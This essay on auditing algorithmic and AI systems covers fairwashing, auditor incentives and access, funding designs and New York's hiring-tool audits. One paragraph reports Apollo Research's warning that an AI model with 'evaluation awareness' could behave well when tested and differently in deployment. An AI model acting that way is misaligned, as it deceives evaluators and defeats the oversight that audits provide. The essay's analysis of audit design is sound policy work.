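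The most striking finding was that the records contained practically no adults aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. No test of the software's outputs could have revealed their absence, because the software never assessed them.

The audit could not establish what caused the disparities. TalentClue's matching rules are proprietary, and neither the agency nor the auditors could see them. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did or which search terms they used. Almost a quarter of the records lacked the candidate's gender, and none included qualifications or experience. Galdón-Clavell therefore presents the disparities as evidence of unequal outcomes, not as proof that the platform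 or the analysts discriminated.

The same candidate can appear in many pairings, so a standard significance test, which treats each pairing as independent, probably overstates how certain the results are. The agency also did not systematically record what happened after it sent employers a shortlist, so the reassuring figure for hiring is less reliable than the figures for shortlisting.

The results also depended on the year. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18 to 9 per cent. An auditor who audited the system only once could have reported a large problem or a small one. Galdón-Clavell therefore recommends continuous monitoring in addition to periodic audits.

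### How a company can mislead its auditor

Unlike Barcelona Activa, which had little apparent reason to deceive anyone, a company facing a fine has a motive, and an auditor who depends on it for evidence is vulnerable to deception. Black-box results match how a system behaves in practice only if the company connects the auditor to the same system that the public uses, although Cen and Alur say the match is guaranteed. Researchers call making an unfair system look fair "fairwashing".

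A company can mislead an auditor with genuine records by choosing which ones to supply. If the auditor asks for 100 files from each group, our bank might pick files that include 60 approvals for group A and 57 for group B. The impact ratio would be 0.95, and every file would be accurate. The auditor can make this harder by drawing the sample herself from a complete log and checking the log's totals against other records, such as the bank's accounts.

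The company can also make its system behave differently for the auditor than for the public, as Volkswagen's software did when it recognised emissions tests. Our bank could raise the ratio to 0.80 by reversing only 60 of the 580 refusals in group B whenever the auditor asked. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes the approval gap as the easiest fairness measure to manipulate, because it depends only on the decisions and not on whether they are right. The paper adds that auditors usually have to notify a company in advance, which gives it time to prepare.

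Auditors and researchers have received unrepresentative evidence, though these cases do not prove deceit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention a data-sharing programme in which scientists discovered inconsistencies in the data Meta had given them. They also mention a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm, where critics found that the algorithm had behaved differently during the study than before it. A company can make such mistakes innocently, but researchers who don't notice them will still reach the wrong conclusion.

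With advanced AI models, even the company may not know that a test is misleading. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates such models, warns about "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. A model that can do this and is also capable of deception could behave well during an evaluation and differently afterwards. Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals, although the results on unfamiliar lies suggest that this access alone will not be enough.

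### What it takes to detect a false answer

An auditor can compare a company's answers with what she already knows. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider an auditor who has a set of cases with known correct answers and tests whether the company's answers are even-handed and whether they are plausible given those cases. They prove that if the company knows her data, it can always find answers that pass both tests, so she has to keep the data secret.

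Secrecy helps, but it does not guarantee detection. In their model, the chance of catching a company depends on δ/τ, where δ is how far the auditor's data lie from the nearest set of perfectly even answers, and τ is how much disagreement with her data she tolerates. If δ is zero, she cannot catch the company, because perfectly even answers match her data. As δ approaches τ, detection becomes certain, because a company that evens out its answers has to depart too far from her data. With a smaller τ, she catches more cheats, but in practice she would also accuse honest companies whose systems merely make different mistakes. Lending poses a further problem, since nobody knows the correct answer for an applicant who never got a loan.

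*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) considers an auditor who sees only the outputs of an interface that the company controls. The company knows the questions and the fairness test, so it can choose answers that pass. The auditor has nothing to compare those answers with, and asking more questions doesn't help. She needs a second source that the company cannot tailor to the audit, such as its public website. Researchers made this kind of comparison during the 2024 European elections and found discrepancies between TikTok's official research interface and its public one.

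If the two sources would otherwise match exactly, a small number of random checks will probably reveal altered answers. When our bank alters 60 of the 1,000 answers for group B, each random check in that group has a 6 per cent chance of finding an altered answer. The chance that 50 checks find at least one is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent.

The data sources an auditor compares seldom match exactly. A hiring tool's audit interface might list each candidate's gender, while its public form asks only for a name. An auditor could infer gender from the last letter of a first name, which works for about 94 per cent of the French names in the researchers' data. Some mismatches will then occur even if the company is honest, so she has to estimate how many to expect and become suspicious only when there are more. She must make this estimate without the company's help, because the company could inflate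 it to hide false answers. In a simulation where a company altered just enough answers to pass the 0.80 benchmark, an auditor who used 127 of her 750 queries for cross-checks caught it 70 per cent of the time. Queries used for cross-checks cannot also be used to measure fairness, so she has to divide her queries between the two tasks.

Auditors could pool their results to get a larger and more varied sample, but a company could then mislead the audit by recruiting only some of them. In a simulation by Biswas and colleagues, two dishonest auditors among 22 were enough to make an unfair system pass. Their proposed defence collects reports in rounds and gives less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent with their own earlier ones. In their tests, this stopped clearly unfair systems from passing even when 49 per cent of the auditors were dishonest. However, Biswas and colleagues assume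 that dishonest auditors do not coordinate, and a company that had recruited several would have good reason to coordinate them.

### Secrecy, privacy and security

Companies have some good reasons to refuse access. Outsiders could expose trade secrets or weaken the controls that prevent misuse of a system, according to *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. They could also expose personal data. An auditor looking for discrimination in lending might need applicants' financial records, so applicants have an interest in limiting the auditor's access as well as in extending it.

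Auditors also need to keep their test cases secret. If the audited bank sees them beforehand, it can prepare its answers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, use the term "mutual privacy" for protecting both the developer's information and the evaluator's hidden tests.

Casper and colleagues describe several compromises. An auditor could analyse a model remotely, running her own procedures on the company's computers without being able to copy the model's parameters. She could develop those procedures on a mock version first. Or she could work in a secure room on the company's premises, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further and calls for embedded evaluators to have the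 same access as employees. Contracts and professional rules can set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors may pose less of a risk than a company's own staff, because rival developers regularly try to hire them away.

These measures answer much of the security objection, but they leave the company in control of the computers. An auditor in a secure room may see a great deal and still depend on the company for all her evidence, so she needs some way to confirm that the model she examines there is the one the public uses.

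Researchers who have no agreement with the company can test its system through the public interface, which often provides a second source of evidence, but they may lose their access or end up in court. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic accountability, said in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) that some companies had used anti-hacking laws and civil suits to stop outsiders from gathering data. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which reviews seven companies' policies, describes how AI companies can also restrict an account or block certain requests.

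A "safe harbour" would protect researchers who test systems in good faith. Brundage and colleagues want it to cover both legal claims and account suspensions, since researchers who are safe from lawsuits still can't test a system if they are locked out of it. To be protected, researchers would have to follow disclosed rules and, if a dispute arose, show that they had done so. Companies could promise much of this without waiting for legislation, but they could also withdraw the promise when a finding embarrassed them. A safe harbour would also only prevent retaliation, and would not oblige a company to hand over anything. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, gives approved researchers a right to some platform data.

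Companies and auditors will disagree about particular requests whatever the rules are. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues note that it doesn't define the term. The disputes can also be technical. Casper and colleagues give the example that sharing a small part of a model's parameters may be harmless, but sharing certain calculations made with them could let someone reconstruct the model. They propose letting a developer object to a specific request and having the objection adjudicated.

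An adjudicator would have to be independent of the company, or the auditor would again depend on the company's permission. She would also need to set deadlines, because the audit cannot begin while the company is still disputing access. The experiments by Goyal, Cen and Ho suggest what she could offer the two sides. If the dispute concerns an approval gap, she might refuse access to the model's internals and order the company to answer many more queries. If the auditor suspects that the answers are false, more queries to the same interface cannot replace access to the internals, so the adjudicator would have to grant that access or access to a source that the company does not control.

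## Who appoints, pays and supervises the auditor

An auditor with full access to a bank's lending system may still have a reason to go easy on the bank if it decides whether to rehire her. Suppose she makes $20,000 on each yearly audit and can expect four more years of work if the bank likes her report, so a harsh report would cost her $80,000. If a lenient report has a 5 per cent chance of coming to light, and exposure would cost her $500,000 in lost business, leniency costs her only $25,000 on average. At a 20 per cent chance of exposure, the average cost rises to $100,000, and she would be better off reporting honestly. She would also gain nothing by pleasing the bank if it had no say in who audits it next year.

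Evidence from other industries suggests that auditors respond to such incentives. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that car owners are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that gives unfavourable results. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. Auditors face more pressure when they also sell the client other services. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, and its fear of losing this client is widely thought to have contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion.

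Comparisons like these can mislead, because auditors who depend heavily on their clients may also differ from other auditors in skill or experience. A trial that assigns auditors at random avoids that problem.

### Polluting factories in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court in Gujarat, India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory in the trial's category hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and reported to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

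The written rules were strict. The board recertified audit teams every two years, a team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification, and a factory that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity. But auditors and factories said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), which was less than it cost to take the readings properly, so presumably some auditors skipped readings. The board trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

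Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. According to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, 233 plants entered the new system and 240 stayed in the old one. The new system made four changes:

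- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurement and leave a modest profit.
- Independent technical agencies repeated a random sample of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a recheck was 20 per cent, but not when one would happen.
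- In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how well their readings matched the rechecks.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look compliant but not suspiciously good. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors in the old system understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average. Those in the new system reported readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher, which closed 50 to 70 per cent of that gap.

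The factories' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28 per cent reduction. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. 3ie, one of the trial's funders, reported that the board was changing its regulations in response.

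Some auditors worked in both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. Dishonest or incompetent auditors therefore can't be the whole problem. Earlier psychological research had suggested that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The trial shows that different incentives can overcome much of that bias, whatever its source.

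The trial does not show which of the four changes mattered most, because each plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the second-year bonus helped by itself, but that evidence does not come from random assignment. The flat fee was also above the market rate, so auditors had more to lose if the board decertified them.

### What carries over from factories to AI

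Gujarat's old system had certification, compulsory rotation and a threat of punishment, all of which people now propose for AI auditors. Its audit reports were still unreliable while factories chose and paid the auditors.

Banning payment for favourable findings would not be enough either. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks AI companies to use evaluators that they do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and that accept no reward that depends on the findings. A company could meet these sensible minimum terms and still pick its evaluator, pay a flat fee and decide each year whether to renew the contract. In Gujarat, the hope of another contract gave auditors a reason to be lenient even without a bonus for a clean report.

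Measurement is harder to carry over to AI audits. The auditors and the agencies that rechecked them used the same technology and standard procedures, and compared the results with a numerical limit. An AI audit sometimes comes close to this. If an auditor calculates our bank's impact ratio from a complete log of decisions, a second auditor who repeats the calculation should get the same number. But if she judges whether a company has adequate safeguards against misuse, a second competent auditor might disagree in good faith. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. In such cases, tying pay to agreement would reward auditors for guessing what the next one will write. A separate randomised trial found that training and peer review made food inspectors more accurate and consistent,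 so these methods can reduce some of the disagreement before anyone introduces bonuses.

An AI system can also change between the audit and the recheck. Pollution varies too, but a developer can replace its whole model in an afternoon. Unless the company preserved the audited version and the software around it, no one could tell whether the audit report was inaccurate or only outdated.

The trial also depended on a regulator that could close factories. If our bank faced no comparable authority, an honest auditor might report its wrongful refusals more accurately without giving the bank any reason to reduce them. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

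### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest, with much larger consequences. An agency grades a security on how likely investors are to get their money back. Before the financial crisis, the banks that put securities together paid for these grades. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues recount in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) how a bank that couldn't get the top grade from one agency would go to another. Agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those grades until the housing market collapsed.

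The government officially recognized the credit rating agencies, but their grades were still unreliable, and not simply because they lacked expertise. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. A second study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

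AI companies choose and pay many of their own evaluators, as bond issuers do with credit rating agencies. But a credit rating predicts a fairly well-defined event, default, and investors eventually find out whether it happened. A loan applicant rejected by an AI system may never learn that an auditor missed the fault that affected her. A lenient AI auditor could therefore keep its reputation longer than a lenient rating agency.

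### Who would choose and pay instead

In 2022, Raji and colleagues compared audit schemes in fields from organic food to nursing homes, and classified ten of them as third-party. In six of these, the audited organisation chose and paid a private auditor, who had to be accredited. Regulators ran and paid for the other four. They concluded that if a company selects the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few obligations afterwards, the audit may be no different in practice from an internal one.

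Under one proposal, a regulator or accreditation body would choose AI auditors, or a central fund would pay them. An audit oversight board would set standards and discipline auditors who broke them. It could also decide whether to require auditor rotation and whether to ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. The proposal leaves open whether legislation or the industry itself should create these arrangements.

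Kalkar and colleagues fill in more of the details. They write about independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that a public authority licenses or designates to assess AI systems, which several US states have begun to write into law. Under their proposal, an audit of our bank's lending system would go roughly like this:

1. Lawmakers decide which uses of AI are risky enough to need an outside audit. A model that assesses loan applicants might qualify, while the same model drafting the bank's emails would not.
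2. The bank and its vendor pay compulsory fees, on a sliding scale, into a common fund before any audit begins.
3. A designation body decides which IVOs are competent to examine lending systems. An IVO that specialises in classroom software would need a separate designation.
4. Qualified IVOs submit audit plans. The fund's administrator chooses among them through a committee, which checks competence and security before it compares prices.
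5. The administrator pays the chosen IVO as it completes agreed stages of the work. The IVO earns no more for a favourable conclusion, and no more for finding a larger number of faults.

The bank could object that an IVO had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. IVOs could not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. A protected reserve in the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

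Kalkar and colleagues draw heavily on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron's collapse to supervise the auditors of listed companies. It is a nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit these companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. Compulsory fees from listed companies and broker-dealers fund the PCAOB, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. But listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the AI proposal goes considerably further than this precedent.

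The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a rival plan, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to audits.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays the auditor | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| US financial auditing | The audited company | The audited company | The PCAOB |
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Technical agencies that repeat readings |
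| Raji and colleagues | A regulator or accreditation body | Ideally a central fund | An audit oversight board |
| Kalkar and colleagues | The fund's administrator | A fund with compulsory fees | The designation body |
| Federation of American Scientists | The clearinghouse | Industry fees that companies opt into | The clearinghouse |

The clearinghouse plan has a serious weakness because participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can stay out. Even generous voluntary funding leaves an overseer partly dependent on the company. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

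Supervision might achieve much of the benefit without a central fund. Raji and colleagues cite studies in which PCAOB inspections improved audit quality and drove weaker auditors out of the market, although companies kept paying their auditors. The Gujarat trial can't show whether a fund would add enough to justify the trouble, because it compared a system without effective inspections with one that had both inspections and central payment. A trial in which some AI companies' auditors were only inspected, while others were also paid centrally, would be more useful than further argument from analogy.

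### Costs, dependence and scarce expertise

Kalkar and colleagues do not estimate what their system would cost, but US financial regulation gives one indication. Research cited by Raji and colleagues found that listed companies spend an average of $2.2 million to meet the reporting requirements introduced after Enron. That would be a minor expense for a large AI developer but a significant one for a small lender, which is a good reason to set fees on a sliding scale. Kalkar and colleagues want companies rather than users to bear the cost, as drug companies pay fees towards the US government's review of their medicines. But a bank with little competition could recover its fee by charging borrowers more.

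The fund would also make auditors dependent on its administrator. An IVO that gets most of its work from one administrator has good reason to please it, and the administrator could favour auditors that keep costs down or avoid political controversy. Kalkar and colleagues try to limit this power through published rules, fixed terms for the selection committee and yearly audits of the fund. But they place the administrator under the designation body for efficiency, while insisting that someone else govern it. That separation could weaken if the two share staff or a budget.

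Competitive bidding reintroduces a problem seen in Gujarat, where price competition had pushed audit fees below the cost of doing the work. The trial there avoided this by fixing the fee in advance. Kalkar and colleagues compare prices only among bids that meet their technical requirements, which helps if the committee can recognise a plan priced too low to carry out.

A shortage of qualified auditors may be the hardest obstacle. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* observes that many assessors are small organisations that can easily come to depend on one client. Random assignment achieves little if only two or three organisations can do the work. Rotation is also difficult because a new auditor may need months to understand a large company's data.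 Raji and colleagues describe mixed evidence on the benefits of rotation, including a study in which changing the lead partner on financial audits brought few gains beyond an initial fresh look.

Qualified evaluators often know the people they are evaluating. Kalkar and colleagues report that the Center for Democracy and Technology found "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and AI company staff, who may share ideas about which risks matter. An auditor with no financial conflict could then overlook the same harms as the company. The center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most and protect AI companies more than the public.

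Job offers can also influence auditors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's separate independence standard because its employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. He also argues that the standard cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Having an outside administrator, rather than the company, invite evaluators would largely remove that pressure, but it would do nothing about job offers. Banning auditors from joining a company they recently audited would help, but it might deter some of the few qualified people.

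Raji and colleagues would enlarge the pool of auditors by accrediting public interest groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics and consultancies. They prefer accreditation by a professional body to government licensing, because licensing tends to reduce the number of practitioners and there is little consistent evidence that it improves their work. Several studies found that licensing rules had no meaningful effect on the quality of accountants. The evidence for training is better, since better-trained teams found significantly more violations in supply-chain audits. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of the fund for training and new entrants, and would phase in requirements as methods improve. Most of the institutions they describe do not exist yet, so such a system could not be fully operational from the start.

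### Auditors who use the company's own AI models

AI tools could ease the shortage of experts, since a language model can read loan files far faster than people can. But the bank's vendor may have used the same model to build or check its system. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that an auditor should therefore be independent of the company's technology as well as its money.

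Suppose the company misses any given fault with probability p, and the auditor does too. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability p². If they always miss the same faults, both miss it with probability p. The correlation r measures where they fall between those extremes, from 0 for unrelated misses to 1 for identical ones. Since the distance from p² to p is p(1 − p), the general formula is:

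chance that both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)

For a company and an auditor who each miss 10 per cent of faults, this gives:

| Correlation r | Chance that both miss a fault | Share of the company's missed faults that the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | None |

The auditor is equally skilled in all three rows, but at a correlation of 0.5 she catches only half as many of the faults the company missed, because her blind spots overlap with the company's.

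Hiring more auditors who use the same model helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model from reliability engineering in which everyone who uses a shared component misses some of the same faults, and each party misses the remaining faults independently. In the middle row of the table, the shared blind spots would cover about 5.3 per cent of all faults, so about 53 out of 1,000 would go undetected however many such auditors the bank's regulator sent. One auditor whose misses were unrelated to the company's would leave only about 10 undetected.

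The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration, and Ghanem and Al-Bander's results also rely on assumed values. They estimate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would find 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect, but this is not a measurement of real audits. There is better evidence that misses overlap. They cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes. An auditor who switches to another vendor's model may therefore gain less independence than she hopes.

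People also share blind spots. In an experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe, Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to the same specification and found that they failed together far more often than expected by chance. Some cases are hard for everyone. Still, a person who reads a random sample of loan files does not rely on the bank's model, so she can catch the model's systematic errors.

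Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three kinds of independence: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor and the company share technology, and whether the company could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades becomes the grade for the whole audit. An auditor whom a regulator appoints and pays could get the top grade for control and still produce a grade 0 audit by relying on the company's own model. This rule is severe, since an audit with one weakness may still find something useful, but it prevents a company from advertising only the best grade. A fund administrator could check for shared technology by asking bidders which AI models they plan to use.

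### Who audits the auditors

Auditors can be careless or have conflicts of interest, and so can the bodies that supervise them. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the designation body review some audits at random, along with high-stakes audits and those that prompt credible complaints. The body could accept an audit, require corrections or declare it materially deficient. An IVO whose conclusions were unsupported would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failings could be denied new assignments or lose its designation.

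The chain of supervision doesn't have to go on forever, because each level can check a sample of the work below it. If every report has a 20 per cent chance of being reliably rechecked, an auditor who falsifies 15 reports has a 3.5 per cent chance (0.8¹⁵) of escaping detection, while one who falsifies two has a 64 per cent chance. Random inspection therefore works much better for firms that audit many lenders than for specialists who examine a handful of AI developers. The specialists' reports may all need rechecking.

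Publication affects how much pressure an inspection creates. The PCAOB does not publish the defects it finds in an audit firm's quality controls if the firm fixes them within 12 months. That gives firms a reason to improve quickly, but it also keeps outsiders from learning how weak the controls were. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of the accounting firm PwC's supply-chain audits, which confidentiality prevented researchers and campaigners from checking.

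The body that inspects auditors must also answer to someone. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the PCAOB, and Kalkar and colleagues want a publicly accountable body to approve their fund's budget and fees. Both arrangements resemble the indirect public accountability that Loi and Spielkamp describe. Citizens would not have to understand each audit, but they would need legislators and courts willing to act when the inspectors failed.

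Even an honest and well-supervised examiner can miss a fault nobody has told it to look for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, regularly tested facial recognition systems for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. *Gender Shades*, a study by outside researchers, drew attention to the problem. In 2019 the agency's own results showed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. An inspector who checked only whether the agency had followed its earlier procedures would probably have found nothing wrong.

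## What compulsory audits of hiring tools and online platforms have produced

A law that requires an audit also determines much of what the auditor will look for. Two such laws, New York City's for software that screens job applicants and the European Union's for the largest online platforms, took effect in the summer of 2023 and have been in force long enough to judge. Under both, the audited organisation still hires and pays the auditor, so their results show how much compulsory audits achieve without the changes to how auditors are appointed and paid that worked in Gujarat.

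### What New York City requires of employers

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer finds the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the employer or the result. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

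The audit is narrow. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor doesn't have to test whether the tool predicts job performance. The audit also doesn't have to cover age, disability or pregnancy, an omission that *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) traces partly to industry lobbying.

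The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply, although other discrimination laws would still apply. Failing to audit, publish or notify carries a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but they note that it is unclear from the text whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant.

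The city expected applicants to read the figures and avoid employers with biased tools, and employers to buy fairer tools to avoid embarrassment or a federal investigation. This could work only if employers published the figures and applicants found them.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

A tool falls under the law only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, it does so only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

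Suppose two companies rent the same screening software. One gives the software's score 60 per cent of the weight when deciding whom to interview. The other says that its recruiters give the score and the applicant's experience equal weight. The law requires only the first company to have an audit, and someone who applies to both has no way to find out which company that is. The law also gives her no formal way to challenge the second company's account of how it uses the score.

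Wright and colleagues tried to measure compliance about four months after enforcement began. They recruited 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers and randomly selected 391 employers from a list mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the searches had missed anything.

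| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. Wright and colleagues explain that these counts don't give a compliance rate, because documents could be missing for many reasons. An employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool is exempt. It might still be looking for an auditor or have chosen to keep its audit private. It might also send its notices by email, or have posted everything somewhere the students didn't look. Compliance among the 267 employers hiring in the city could therefore be anywhere from about 5 per cent, if all of them used a tool that the law covers, to 100 per cent, if only the 14 that published audits did.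 The study can't narrow that range, a condition that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The replies to the emails suggest how employers used their discretion. Of the 26 employers that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Employers chose whether to reply, so the proportion is weak evidence about the rest.

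The law makes the audit compulsory, but many employers can in effect decline it, at some legal risk, by interpreting the law's definitions to exclude themselves.

An employer with a bad result also has a reason not to publish it. A federal agency or a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published ratio below 0.8 as evidence, and the employer's own lawyer might reasonably advise that a city fine is the smaller risk. In a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people working within the New York regime. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, produce ratios below 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8.

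The interviewees sell audits, and a claim that most tools are biased is good for their business. But the published figures are at least consistent with that claim. One employer took down its report before the students began their search, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer when the researchers asked why.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. About 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published an audit. More than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two figures exaggerates how many audits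 are missing.

In this larger collection, 53 per cent of audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. The earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386 counted individual ratios rather than audits. Those 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio had a 2.3 per cent chance of being low, independently of the others, a report would have about a 50 per cent chance (1 − 0.977³⁰) of containing at least one. Real ratios aren't independent, and Gerchick and colleagues counted individual audits over a longer period, so this explains the difference only roughly. Still, an employer can truthfully say that nearly all its ratios are fine when one group is doing badly. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

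The missing data matter more than the reported ratios. Applicants often don't state their race or sex, and 83 per cent of the audits lacked this information for some of the people the tool had assessed. A few lacked it for far more people than they included. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference this could make. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, then the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in this range:

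s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose 45 of 100 known Black applicants advance and the most selected group's rate is 50 per cent, so the reported ratio is 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all of them were Black, the rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 45/150, if none of the 50 advanced, to 95/150, if all of them did, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. By this calculation, 70 per cent of the ratios in published audits that gave the necessary numbers could have been below 0.8. This worst case assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that they resembled the known applicants, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

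Some of the evidence had little to do with the tool. The rules let an auditor use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16 per cent of reports did so. One audit generated its applicants' scores with a random number function. Scores drawn at random from the same range can differ between groups only by chance, so they provide no evidence about the software. Another audit used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

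Audits that used real applicants' data had a different weakness. Employers may pool their data with other users of the same tool, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all of which used tools from HireVue, the screening company whose earlier audit had drawn criticism. For tools that give scores, the law's measure compares how often each group scores above the median, so it can also fail to show disparities among the applicants an employer selects. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio is 1, but an employer who interviews only the top tenth could still interview only men.

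Auditors had trouble getting better evidence. The law puts its duties on employers, but most employers rent their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's code or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also allow an auditor to leave out past periods of data if the report discloses the choice. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that this much discretion could help a company that wanted to cherry-pick its data.

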